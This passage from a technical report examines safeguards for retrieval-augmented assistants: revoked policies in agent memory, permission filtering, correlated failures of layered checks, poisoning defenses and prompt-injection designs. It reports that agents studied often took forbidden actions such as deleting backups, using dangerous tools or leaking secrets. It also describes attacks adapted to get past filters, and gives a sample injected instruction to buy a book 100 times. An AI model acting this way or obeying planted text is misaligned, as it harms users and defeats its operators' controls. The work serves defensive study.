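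The 43.1% rate also depends on the mix of scenarios. In four scenarios, the builder's instructions had no rule against the harmful action, and agents took it 81.0% of the time. In the other five, the instructions explicitly forbade it and the rate was 12.9%, mostly because of one scenario about deleting backups. The two groups differed in other ways too, so the rule may not explain the whole gap, but an explicit ban did not always prevent the action.

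### Why a guardrail at the tool made no difference

In a separate test, the researchers gave agents tools for reading files, running shell commands, sending data out and calling an approved service. The tools were decoys that recorded each attempt without carrying it out. Four new scenarios again paired a revoked permission with a current ban, and the researchers ran each defense 360 times on Graphiti.

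With no defense, agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs. The retrieval filter reduced the rate to 2.2%. A guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands left the rate at 17.2%, and agents leaked a secret in seven runs, compared with nine without the guardrail.

The guardrail refused a command in only nine runs, and no agent got around those refusals. It failed because its list of dangerous commands did not include most of what the agents did. The revoked policy had led them to actions that looked routine, and the guardrail had no information about which policy was in force.

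Shen and colleagues conclude that the place to enforce revocation is the point where the agent reads its memory. Their test doesn't fully support this, because it covered only one guardrail, which judged commands by how dangerous they looked. A guardrail that compared each tool call with the current policy, much as Zhu and Wang's system compares calls with its permits, would have had the information this one lacked. Even with the retrieval filter, agents used a dangerous tool in eight runs without having read any revoked policy, so a check on tool calls would still have been useful.

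### When the old record has no mark

A retrieval filter can remove only items that have been marked. The researchers also gave the memory systems ordinary prose that contradicted the old policy and left each system to detect the change. Zep recorded the revocation in six of the nine scenarios, Graphiti in four, and the other three systems in none. Zep doesn't expose its marks to the applications that use it, so a builder could not have filtered on them.

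To fill this gap, the researchers built a guard that sits between the agent and its memory. It withholds records marked revoked, then looks for pairs of records that contradict each other and withholds the older one. When records had no dates, an early version used the order of the search results to judge age, but that order reflects relevance. On a memory system that supplied no metadata, the guard withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, raising the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version withholds a contradicted record only if timestamps show that it is older. Otherwise it keeps both and reports the conflict.

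That version had mixed results after the prose updates. On mem0 it prevented every unsafe action, while the ordinary filter let through 5 in 810 trials in one configuration and 24 in 810 in the other. On Zep it caught only 4 of 14 revoked records. Across all the systems it withheld 22 of 132 current records, so a builder who adds such a guard will probably lose some valid information.

Agents can also preserve a revoked rule in records that aren't marked as revoked. In another test on Graphiti, the researchers stored the decisions of agents that had followed a revoked policy as ordinary records. With the retrieval filter on, new agents working on related tasks took the unsafe action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs. The filter removed the policy but not the decision records, because nothing marked them as revoked. When Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way, it kept few of them as current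 records, and the rate of unsafe actions was 7.5% to 12.8%. A memory system could record which policy each decision relied on, so that revoking the policy also flags the decision, but the researchers did not test this.

The filter also has to cover every search, which security engineers call complete mediation. In a test with three agents sharing one memory, a reviewing agent ran its own search for the policy. When the agent doing the work had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3% of cases, because its search had returned the same revoked policy. Filtering all three agents' searches eliminated the unsafe choices.

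Some searches should still include revoked records. An auditor who asks what the rule was last year needs the old policy, which is why these systems keep it. A builder can provide a separate search for such questions that labels each record with its dates, and block agents that take actions from using it.

### Filtering before or after the search

A permission filter can run before or after the search. If it runs first, the search considers only documents the user is allowed to read. If it runs afterward, the search ranks the whole collection and keeps the top k documents, and the filter then drops any the user isn't allowed to read, which can leave fewer than k. In both designs, the generator reads only permitted text, provided the filter works.

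Filtering afterward can leave very little. Suppose a staff member may read a fraction f of the collection, and permission has nothing to do with relevance. The expected number of documents left is

k × f

With k = 10 and f = 0.02, that is 0.2 documents. Most searches would therefore return nothing, even if the collection held several useful files that the person was allowed to see. To get five on average, the search would have to fetch 5 / 0.02 = 250 documents. The loss is usually smaller because people tend to ask about their own work. It is worst in cases like the tenants' repair files, where hundreds of similar documents belong to different people.

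Filtering first avoids the problem when the software compares the question with every permitted vector. Filtering first is harder with a faster kind of index that follows links between neighboring vectors. If most of a document's neighbors are forbidden, the search may slow down or miss permitted documents. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) proposes indexes that group documents by who may read them. These indexes store some documents more than once, within a storage limit.

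The designs also differ in how safely they fail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three of them.

| Design | Advantage | Drawback | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on stored permissions during the search | Most vector databases support it | A policy change can mean updating every chunk | Adequate if the metadata are reliable |
| Separate collections for different groups | A search cannot cross the boundary | Duplicate documents and many collections | Strong for the most sensitive documents |
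| Filter after the search | Simple, and independent of the database | The database has already released forbidden text | Insufficient alone |

The book's running example combines all three methods by filtering on stored permissions, checking the results again afterward and keeping the most restricted documents in a separate collection.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, also finds late checks far riskier than early ones. It cites work by Budigi and Sirigiri in which enforcing permissions in the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If both rates come from 1,000 queries, the difference is only two leaks, and zero leaks is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%. The mechanism is a better argument than the count, because if the database never returns a forbidden document, a later mistake in the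 application's code can't pass it to the generator.

### Permissions that go out of date

AWS nevertheless recommends a check after the search, because the permissions in a vector database are usually copies. The database updates them only periodically, so a person who loses access to a file may still be able to retrieve it until the next update. The copied permissions are also hard to filter on accurately when users belong to hundreds of groups.

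In its example, an employee named Bob works in sales and on Project A. When he asks about the status of his project, a filter on confidentiality labels removes Project B, and the search returns files on Projects A and C. Bob has no right to see Project C either. The application checks the original file store to see which folders he can currently read, and drops the Project C file before it writes the prompt.

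How long a copied permission stays out of date depends on how often the index updates. Microsoft says that its search service applies confidentiality labels as they stood when the indexer last ran, so if the indexer runs every night, a file that becomes confidential at nine in the morning may stay available all day. The copies can also be incomplete. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* gives a limit of 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file and 32 for a file in one of its other storage systems, and warns that the service may not enforce entries beyond the limit.

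A builder can get most of the benefits of both approaches by filtering on the copied permissions during the search and then checking the few remaining documents at the source. AWS offers a two-stage check for SharePoint files that stays current between updates. This combination errs on the safe side, because a document that someone gained access to this morning may be missing from their results until the copied permissions are next updated, but one they lost access to disappears immediately. Each search also needs an extra request to the source, which adds delay and can fail.

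The software also needs a safe default for when a check fails or the user's identity is missing. If Microsoft's service cannot evaluate permissions, it returns an error and no documents. But two preview versions from 2025 returned every document if the application presented its own valid credentials but no user token, so a builder who forgot the token could have exposed the whole index. Since November 2025, the service has withheld protected documents in that case.

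### Leaks from workplace assistants

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers unauthorized access, leaks between customers who share a database, planted data, and embedding inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs much of a text from its vector. Because of inversion, vectors need the same protection as the documents they represent. OWASP recommends databases that enforce permissions, strict separation between groups of users, and retrieval logs that nobody can alter.

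The entry fell from eighth to ninth in the 2026 list, and the security company Invicti reports that the entry's scope has not changed. Many leaks through retrieval would also count under the higher-ranked entry on sensitive information disclosure, so the low rank does not make retrieval leaks a minor problem.

In 2025 the security company Lasso found that Microsoft's Copilot could still provide data from GitHub repositories that their owners had since made private. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) explains that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had kept copies from when the repositories were public. The blog post *Private GitHub Data Lingers in Copilot Training* quotes Lasso's count of more than 20,000 repositories belonging to more than 16,000 organizations. According to Lasso's account, republished by the AI Incident Database,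 Microsoft rated the problem as low severity but removed Bing's links to the copies within two weeks. The copies were stale, and Copilot's language model had no way to detect that the owners had changed the setting.

In June 2025, the work-management company Asana found a bug in the server that connects its data to AI assistants. No outside attacker caused the bug. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), it could have shown one organization's projects and tasks to users in other organizations. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) puts the number of affected customers at about 1,000.

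Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that Copilot Chat summarized emails marked confidential, although companies had set policies to prevent it. The emails were in users' own sent and draft folders, and Turner reports in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that, according to Microsoft, nobody saw information they were not already authorized to see. If so, the permission check worked, but the check that should have kept labeled emails from the model failed.

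Even a perfect permission filter will release a document if its permissions are too broad. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view, but this is often far more than anyone intended. Companies share whole sites with all staff, create public links and leave group memberships unreviewed for years. Before assistants, an employee might have needed many hours to find a sensitive file exposed this way. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his firm had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access to it. Zenity sells protection against this, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. The remedy is to correct the permissions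 at the source, preferably before connecting an assistant to the documents.

Correct permissions don't protect against planted text either. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the user may be entitled to read the document that contains it.

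## Are several layers of defense better than one checkpoint?

A permission filter can keep the neighbor's entry code private, but it won't stop a page of false repair advice, so a builder who faces both problems needs at least two safeguards. It is less obvious whether to add a second or third safeguard against the same problem, such as a document filter and an answer filter that both check for planted advice. Defense in depth means adding them, while a single checkpoint means relying on one good check in the right place.

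### What older engineering principles recommend

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for shared computers. Two of them, complete mediation and least privilege, came up earlier in the discussion of agent memory and tool routers. In the housing association's assistant, complete mediation means that every route to a file's contents, including document search, agent memory and stored copies of earlier answers, goes through the permission check. Least privilege means that a component that searches repair manuals can't open tenants' files at all.

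Neither principle requires several checks of the same kind. One check that nothing can bypass satisfies complete mediation. Economy of mechanism, another of the eight principles, is to keep designs small and simple, because normal use rarely exposes a hole in a protection mechanism. Separation of privilege does support having two checks, as with a bank deposit box that needs two keys. Different people hold the keys, so no single accident or betrayal can open the box. Two similar language models that read the same page provide less of this protection, because the same text could mislead both.

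The end-to-end argument is a reason to check late. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) uses the example of copying a file between two computers. The disk, the memory, the software or the network can damage the file. A perfect network would remove only one of those risks, so the copying program would still have to compare the finished copy with the original. Once it does, the network's checks only save time by making retries rarer.

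Programmers at MIT relied on a network that checked data on each hop between gateways, but not while a gateway copied it internally. One gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied, and these errors gradually corrupted parts of an operating system's source code.

Query filters and document filters resemble those checks on each hop. Each may be right to pass its own input, but the generator may still combine harmless pages into a harmful answer, as happened in the Wikipedia experiment. Only a check on the finished answer covers that case. Earlier filters are worth having if they take little compute and leave less for the last check to catch.

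The comparison with file copying is limited because a program can retry a bad copy, but nobody can take back an entry code that a tenant has read. The last check must therefore come before the answer or action takes effect, and it must have the right information. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and warn designers to identify the end points with care. The end point for a harmful answer is the text the user will see, while for a permission it is the search, where the software can apply the access record.

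System safety engineers start from the whole system instead. Leveson's *Safety-III* gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but safe to fire only in the desert. Similarly, an accurate embedder may be harmless when used to search a landlord's manuals and dangerous when used to search a laboratory's internal records.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that defenses against misuse of language models belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. In their example, a phishing email often looks like an ordinary work email because the malicious part is the page it links to, which the model never sees. To avoid writing phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write emails. They also argue that a company can judge hundreds of queries from one account more easily than a single query.

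They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material, and say the argument is weaker for problems like prompt injection. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but rejects any blanket rule, since some measures work best in the model and others in the system around it. An embedder has even less context than a chat model, so the argument is stronger against relying on a safe embedder.

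A whole-system approach to safety doesn't necessarily require more layers. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) ranks redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, because it works only when parts fail at random. It describes an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals out of each one. A safety device can even cause an accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra precaution broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. An early version of the memory guard in the revocation study failed similarly when it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one.

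Dulac and colleagues prefer to remove the hazard where possible. The housing association could do that by keeping entry codes out of searchable files.

### What a second layer adds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states the usual argument for layers as a product. If filters miss attacks independently, with miss rates m₁, m₂ and so on, then

P(all miss) = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1%. If their misses are correlated, the formula for two filters becomes

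P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where φ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent misses. Filters with equal miss rates have a correlation of 1 if exactly the same attacks get past both. With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. The second filter then reduces misses from 10% to 5.5%, a much smaller gain than the product suggests.

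Each layer can also block harmless items. If the false positives are independent, with rates f₁, f₂ and so on, the share of harmless traffic that at least one layer blocks is

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

Four layers with a rate of 5% each block 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of harmless traffic.

The table compares two cases in which each filter alone misses 10% of attacks. In the first, the filters' misses are independent. In the second, 5.3% of attacks defeat every filter of this kind, and each filter independently misses 5% of the rest, so the correlation between any two filters' misses is 0.5.

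| Layers | Missed, independent | Missed, some attacks defeat all | Harmless traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.3% | 18.5% |

In the second case, the third and fourth layers add almost no protection, but each blocks more than four additional percentage points of the harmless traffic. False positives may overlap too, which would lower the figures in the last column. If all four layers wrongly flagged the same items, the total would stay at 5%.

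Even the second layer may not be worth adding when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are attacks. With correlated misses, a second filter stops 4.5 more attacks on average but blocks about 4,700 more harmless requests. The builder could instead block a request only when both filters flag it. With independent errors, that would reduce false positives to 0.25% but raise the miss rate to 19%.

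### How often real layers fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the correlation for five checks on agents' actions. The test used 1,119 labeled actions, of which 560 deserved blocking. One check was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. The other four were language-model judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, including versions of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

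| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

These figures count an action as caught if a check refers it to a person. They imply a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges' failures, not far from the 0.5 in the worked example. The rules and the judge failed almost independently.

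Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the measured joint miss rate, and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge count as about 2.1. When referrals counted as misses, all six pairs of judges, including pairs from different suppliers, had significantly correlated misses, so buying a second judge from another company doesn't guarantee that the two will miss independently.

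A check's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to other checks. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with referrals counted as misses. But every group of three judges already caught the same cases, so the extra rules caught nothing that any group had missed.

However, the result for rules depends on the test. The rules had been tuned on one of the three collections of actions and patched after failures on another. On the third, which covered subjects they did not target, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions that should have been blocked. The study also included no attacks adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

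Layers can fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Two runs of the same attack on the same undefended model tended to succeed on the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Request difficulty explained 71% to 83% of the association between safeguards, depending on the method. Yang's estimates for the judges were lower, at 32% to 62%.

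Four of the seven safeguards in that test hardly acted as layers, because they returned the unprotected model's own response to nearly every adversarial prompt. The guard model did far more, but how much it helped depended on the attack. It cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, while another attack with a thirtieth of the budget still succeeded 19% of the time. A builder who wants to know what a layer adds has to test the pipeline with and without it, against more than one attack.

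### Layers against planted documents

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, ran such a comparison on a two-layer system, not to be confused with Cheng and colleagues' filter of the same name. The first layer is an embedder trained to rank false versions of a passage below the true one. The second layer tests how much each retrieved document affects the answer. The generator, GPT-4o-mini, answers once with all five documents and then five more times, leaving out a different document each time. Each document i gets the score

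Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

where sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the document, ΔHᵢ is the drop in the model's uncertainty when the document is absent, and λ is 0.5. The filter removes the document with the highest score before the generator writes the final answer.

The table shows results for a collection in which 10% of the items were poisoned.

| Defense | Attack success | Right document in first five |
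|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 25.9% |
| Trained embedder | 7.2% | 31.9% |
| Filter | 0.0% | 25.9% |
| Both | 0.0% | 31.4% |

The filter stopped every measured attack with or without the trained embedder, so the experiment gives no evidence that two layers are safer than the filter alone. The trained embedder improved search, but with 5% of the items poisoned, it was more vulnerable on its own than the ordinary one (9.1% compared with 6.1%).

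The zero success rates are also uncertain, because only 33 to 190 questions were open to attack in each test condition. No successes in 190 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.6%, and no successes in 33 with one as high as about 9%. The attack was also weak, and no question had more than one planted document among its results. If two documents make the same false claim, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so the filter may miss both. The researchers acknowledge this weakness but have not yet measured it. The filter can also remove a genuine page that contains a unique fact, such as the only page about an unusual boiler. It needs six calls to the generator for each question, although some can run in parallel.

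A second study shows that a layer's value depends on which others are in use. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested combinations of three layers in a system that searches building rules. The retrieval layer improved the result by 0.435 on its own but by only 0.148 when the generation layer was also on. It removed planted passages that the generation layer would otherwise have had to reject. The generation layer still withheld some correct answers.

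Neither study tested its layers against attacks adapted to them. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-layer defense against both adapted and unadapted attacks. The first layer screens documents as they enter the collection. The second ranks retrieved documents partly by how trustworthy the system rates them. In the third, language models from three suppliers answer the question and the system compares their answers.

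| Question set and attack | No defense | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, standard attack | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, adapted attack | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, adapted attack | 86% | 85% |

The three-layer defense looks excellent against the standard PoisonedRAG attack, but it was no better than no defense against an attacker who had adapted to the first layer. All 500 adapted documents in the test got past that layer, and the other two layers did not make up for its failure.

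The later layers failed because the three language models, though from different suppliers, all received the same documents, so planted text could mislead all three at once. The models reached 0.96 agreement while the attack succeeded close to 99% of the time. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the later layers to work as long as planted documents were a minority, but on one question set the measured limit was about 21% of the retrieved documents. They suggest having a model answer from each document separately and then combining the answers, as some other defenses do, so that one planted document can't influence how the model reads the others.

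### The limits of cheap filters

Most filters use much less compute than the generator. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can prevent a filter from working. The proof concerns a filter that checks prompts before they reach a language model. The filter's developers may send the model test prompts, but the filter can't use the model's internal workings and must run significantly faster than the model.

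The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a known amount of computing time to solve. In the construction, the model has enough time to solve a puzzle that contains a harmful request, but the filter doesn't. The filter therefore can't tell harmful prompts from innocent ones and would have to let both through or block both.

The theorem shows that such models can exist, not that any current model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be contrived, but add that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. The result also assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

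Giving the filter more computing time overcomes the limit in this theorem, but not in all of them. In another construction, the model and the attacker share a secret, and no practical filter can recognize the harmful prompts. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters that read the model's answers. This limit holds even if the filter runs longer than the model, but only when the harm in an answer is itself hard to recognize.

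The researchers conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee for such filters, but a filter can still stop many ordinary attacks. In a retrieval pipeline, the proof is a reason to keep safety training in the generator even when components that use less compute screen its input. It also supports putting more compute into checks that can run in advance. A large model can take its time examining a document when it enters the collection, but a check during the search has to finish in a fraction of a second.

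A query filter's judgment also doesn't determine how the retriever treats the query, because a text guard and an embedding model can judge the same input differently (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, November 2026).

### Fixed rules at the point of action

A rule in ordinary software can avoid many of these problems because it doesn't have to interpret the text. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 conference talk, Brauchler of the security company NCC Group argues that filters around a model are a useful extra layer but not a security boundary. Their protection is statistical, and Brauchler expects attackers to get past every one of them eventually. Brauchler showed successful attacks, including one in which retrieval exposed administrator passwords.

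In the talk, Brauchler recommends using software the model can't see or change to limit each tool call to the user's permissions. If a planted page leads the housing assistant to request a neighbor's file, the request fails because the tenant has no right to open it. Brauchler also recommends withdrawing powerful tools whenever untrusted text enters the model's input.

In one of the talk's examples, a user asks about the weather, and the weather service's reply includes an instruction to buy a book 100 times. If the model that reads the reply has no purchasing tool, the instruction has no effect. When the user then decides to buy a raincoat, a model with few privileges reads the product reviews and passes only the number of a suitable coat to the model that can make purchases. The purchasing model never reads the reviews, and the user confirms the purchase. The confirmation must come from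 the software and show the real action, because a manipulated model could ask the user to approve a friend request and then transfer money.

Brauchler suggests that builders test a design by imagining an attacker in place of every model that reads untrusted text, then working out what damage the attacker could do. The design relies on a model behaving well to prevent that damage.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a complete system built on the same idea. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each call. If a tenant asks the assistant to send a repair report to the association's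 plumber, a sentence in the report can't add a payment to the program. A policy can also stop the report from going to an address taken from an untrusted page.

CaMeL was modestly less useful than an undefended agent on AgentDojo, finishing 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84%. But AgentDojo has few tasks whose steps become clear only as the agent works. Agents with a simple tool filter rarely finished such tasks, and CaMeL, though more flexible, also has to settle the structure of its program before it reads untrusted text. Somebody must also write and maintain the policies, and users may approve calls without reading them if a policy requires approval too often.

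*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six designs that make this trade-off in different ways. All of them limit an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger an action with serious consequences. In the strictest, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. That could suit an assistant that books repair visits, but not one that summarizes a tenant's letters. A less strict design lets the model read results but makes it commit to a plan first. Planted text then can't make the agent send an extra email, but it can still change the content of a planned one.

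Such rules work only when there is a record or an action to control. If a planted page leads the assistant to tell a tenant to drill out a lock that just needed oil, only a safeguard that judges the advice or its source could catch the mistake.

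## Who is responsible for safety: the component's supplier or the system's builder?

The housing association probably downloaded or rented its assistant's embedder, reranker and generator from other companies, then added its own files, permissions and tools. If the assistant repeats advice from a planted page and tells a tenant to drill out a lock, the association could blame the companies whose models found and repeated the advice. Those companies could answer that they never saw the page and didn't know who would rely on it.

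### What suppliers publish about embedders

Suppliers usually describe an open model in a model card, a public page that covers its training, test results and known limits. Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card* describes a small embedder from 2025. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Embed-8B-BF16* (2026) describes an embedder that scored highest on a multilingual search benchmark in July 2026. Qwen's card for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B also lists the related rerankers and shows about 7 million downloads in a month.

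| Embedder | Safety tests | Screening of training data | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | None reported | Removed child sexual abuse material and some personal data, and filtered for quality and safety | Google's prohibited-use policy |
| Nemotron-3-Embed-8B | None reported | Recorded where every dataset came from, but reports no screening for harmful content | License terms only |
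| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | None reported | None reported | None reported |

All three cards report search performance in detail. Suppliers may have run safety tests that the cards don't report, but a builder can't rely on unpublished results.

In the safety form on its model card, NVIDIA entered "None" for measures against bias and "Not Applicable" for physical safety impact. The one known risk it lists is that the model may fail to retrieve the correct passage. By that standard, the model works correctly when it retrieves a burglary guide for someone planning a burglary. NVIDIA's entry for another embedder, *Llama 3.2 NeMo Retriever Embedding 1B*, has the same answer on physical safety.

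NVIDIA also answered "None" when asked about personal data that could be generated or reverse-engineered. That answer presumably refers to the training data. OWASP warns that attackers can reconstruct much of a text from its vector, so a landlord's vectors of tenants' files could still expose personal data.

Google's newest open embedder, EmbeddingGemma 2, has fewer restrictions than the one in the table. Google's *EmbeddingGemma* page offers it under Apache 2.0, an open-source license that doesn't limit what people use the model for. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on seven sets of benchmarks covering text, code, images, video, documents, speech and other sounds. None of the sets was designed to measure how the model handles harmful requests or planted text.

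The paper does discuss one sensitive property, the speaker's gender. Sorting speech recordings by the model's vectors alone produced groups that hardly matched gender, with a score of 0.40, while a simple classifier trained on the vectors scored 66.40 on a related test. The researchers welcome both results, because the vectors mostly represent what people say but keep other information for those who need it. A builder can therefore still recover a sensitive trait that the supplier has made less prominent.

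The same companies treat safety as a separate product. Google's *Safer and Multimodal* recommends ShieldGemma 2, a guard model for images, as a filter on what enters a vision-language model or leaves an image generator. NVIDIA lists false positives and false negatives among the known risks of its content-safety classifier, but lists nothing similar on its embedder cards. The builder has to decide to add such a filter and then find a suitable threshold. Google reported ShieldGemma 2's results as the best F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms into a single number, so a builder would need to measure the two error rates separately.

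### Is an embedder a general-purpose model under EU law?

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The law defines these as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn that definition into a rough test with two conditions:

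training compute > 10²³ FLOP, and

the model can generate language, or generate images or video from text

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the calculations a computer performs during training. The Commission chose these kinds of output because models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, while image and video generators can produce a wide range of content.

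An embedder outputs only a vector, so it fails the second condition however much compute its supplier used. EmbeddingGemma 2 probably falls short of the first as well. A common rule of thumb gives

6 × parameters × training tokens = 6 × 744 million × 2.9 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

or about an eighth of the threshold. The estimate leaves out the training of Gemma 4, the family of language models from which Google built the embedder.

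That omission could matter because the European Commission treats everything a supplier does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Google made both Gemma 4 and the embedder, so someone could argue that the embedder is legally a late stage of Gemma 4, which can generate text. The better argument is probably that the embedder can no longer generate text, which is the ability the test depends on. Google's July 2026 summary of Gemma 4's training data (Google, 2026) gives five models as examples of the family, none of them an embedder, but it came out before the paper on EmbeddingGemma 2.

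NVIDIA's position is different because it built Nemotron-3-Embed from another company's chat model, Ministral. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a supplier's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit for most models is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. NVIDIA reports more than 50 million training samples for its 8-billion-parameter embedder. Training it once on 50 million samples averaging 1,000 tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of that limit.

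A speech-transcription model may exceed the compute threshold and generate text, but the Commission excludes it if it can do nothing else well. A model that fails this test can still count if it is unusually general. EmbeddingGemma 2 could be included because it can search, classify and group text, pictures, sound and video, and its developers call it general-purpose. The objection is that it does all of this by producing vectors, which other software must then compare or classify. The Commission's examples of models that generate none of the listed outputs are for chess, video games and weather, and are much narrower than EmbeddingGemma 2.

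An embedder therefore most likely falls outside these rules, but this is inferred from guidelines that don't mention embedders. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

Rerankers are harder to classify as a group. A cross-encoder that outputs only a relevance score should fail the test for the same reason as an embedder. But some pipelines use a large chat model to rank documents. That model can still generate text, so it remains a general-purpose model even when a builder uses it only to return a list of numbers.

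### What the classification would change

Even if the EU did count an embedder as a general-purpose model, the Act would not require it to refuse anything. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the ordinary duties mostly concern information. A supplier must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. It must also give builders information such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, how to integrate it and where its training data came from. The Commission set August 2, 2026 as the date it would start enforcing these duties with fines.

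Duties to assess and reduce risk apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The threshold is several hundred times the estimated training compute of EmbeddingGemma 2.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they have systemic risk, although their suppliers still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Qwen's embedders and rerankers and EmbeddingGemma 2 are all released under Apache 2.0. If these models counted as general-purpose, their suppliers could probably claim the exemption, provided they met its other conditions. So builders who download a model and run it themselves, and therefore most need documentation, might have no right to it under these rules.

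A supplier could forbid some uses and still keep the exemption. The European Commission accepts open licenses with specific safety restrictions, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and target uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A supplier could, for example, forbid using an embedder to track down people in hiding. The license would give the supplier grounds to object to such use, though it couldn't stop anybody from running the model.

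The builder's position is clearer. When a company builds an AI system on another company's general-purpose model and puts it into service in the EU, the model's supplier keeps the duties for the model, and the builder may become the provider of the system, with any duties the Act sets for that kind of system. The housing association could therefore expect documentation from its generator's supplier, unless an exemption applies, but probably not from its embedder's supplier. It would still be responsible for an assistant that uses both.

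A supplier can also pass its role as provider to the builder. If the supplier first provides a general-purpose model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use on the EU market, a builder who puts the model into an EU product anyway also becomes the model's provider. Builders should therefore read the terms of use before choosing a component.

The guidelines cover only the AI Act and expressly leave liability to other laws, so they don't determine who pays when a tenant suffers harm. A supplier with no duties under the Act might still have to defend itself in court.

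### What only a supplier can do

The main argument for making suppliers responsible is that one change by a supplier can protect many systems. When Microsoft made its search service withhold protected documents if the user's identity was missing, each builder no longer had to discover that gap separately.

Some improvements are also possible only during training. A builder who sets a minimum similarity score needs the scores to mean roughly the same thing from one question to the next, and for many embedders they don't. Schechter Vera and colleagues worked on this by adding a penalty to the training of EmbeddingGemma 2. For queries, it is the average, over all pairs of different queries in a batch, of

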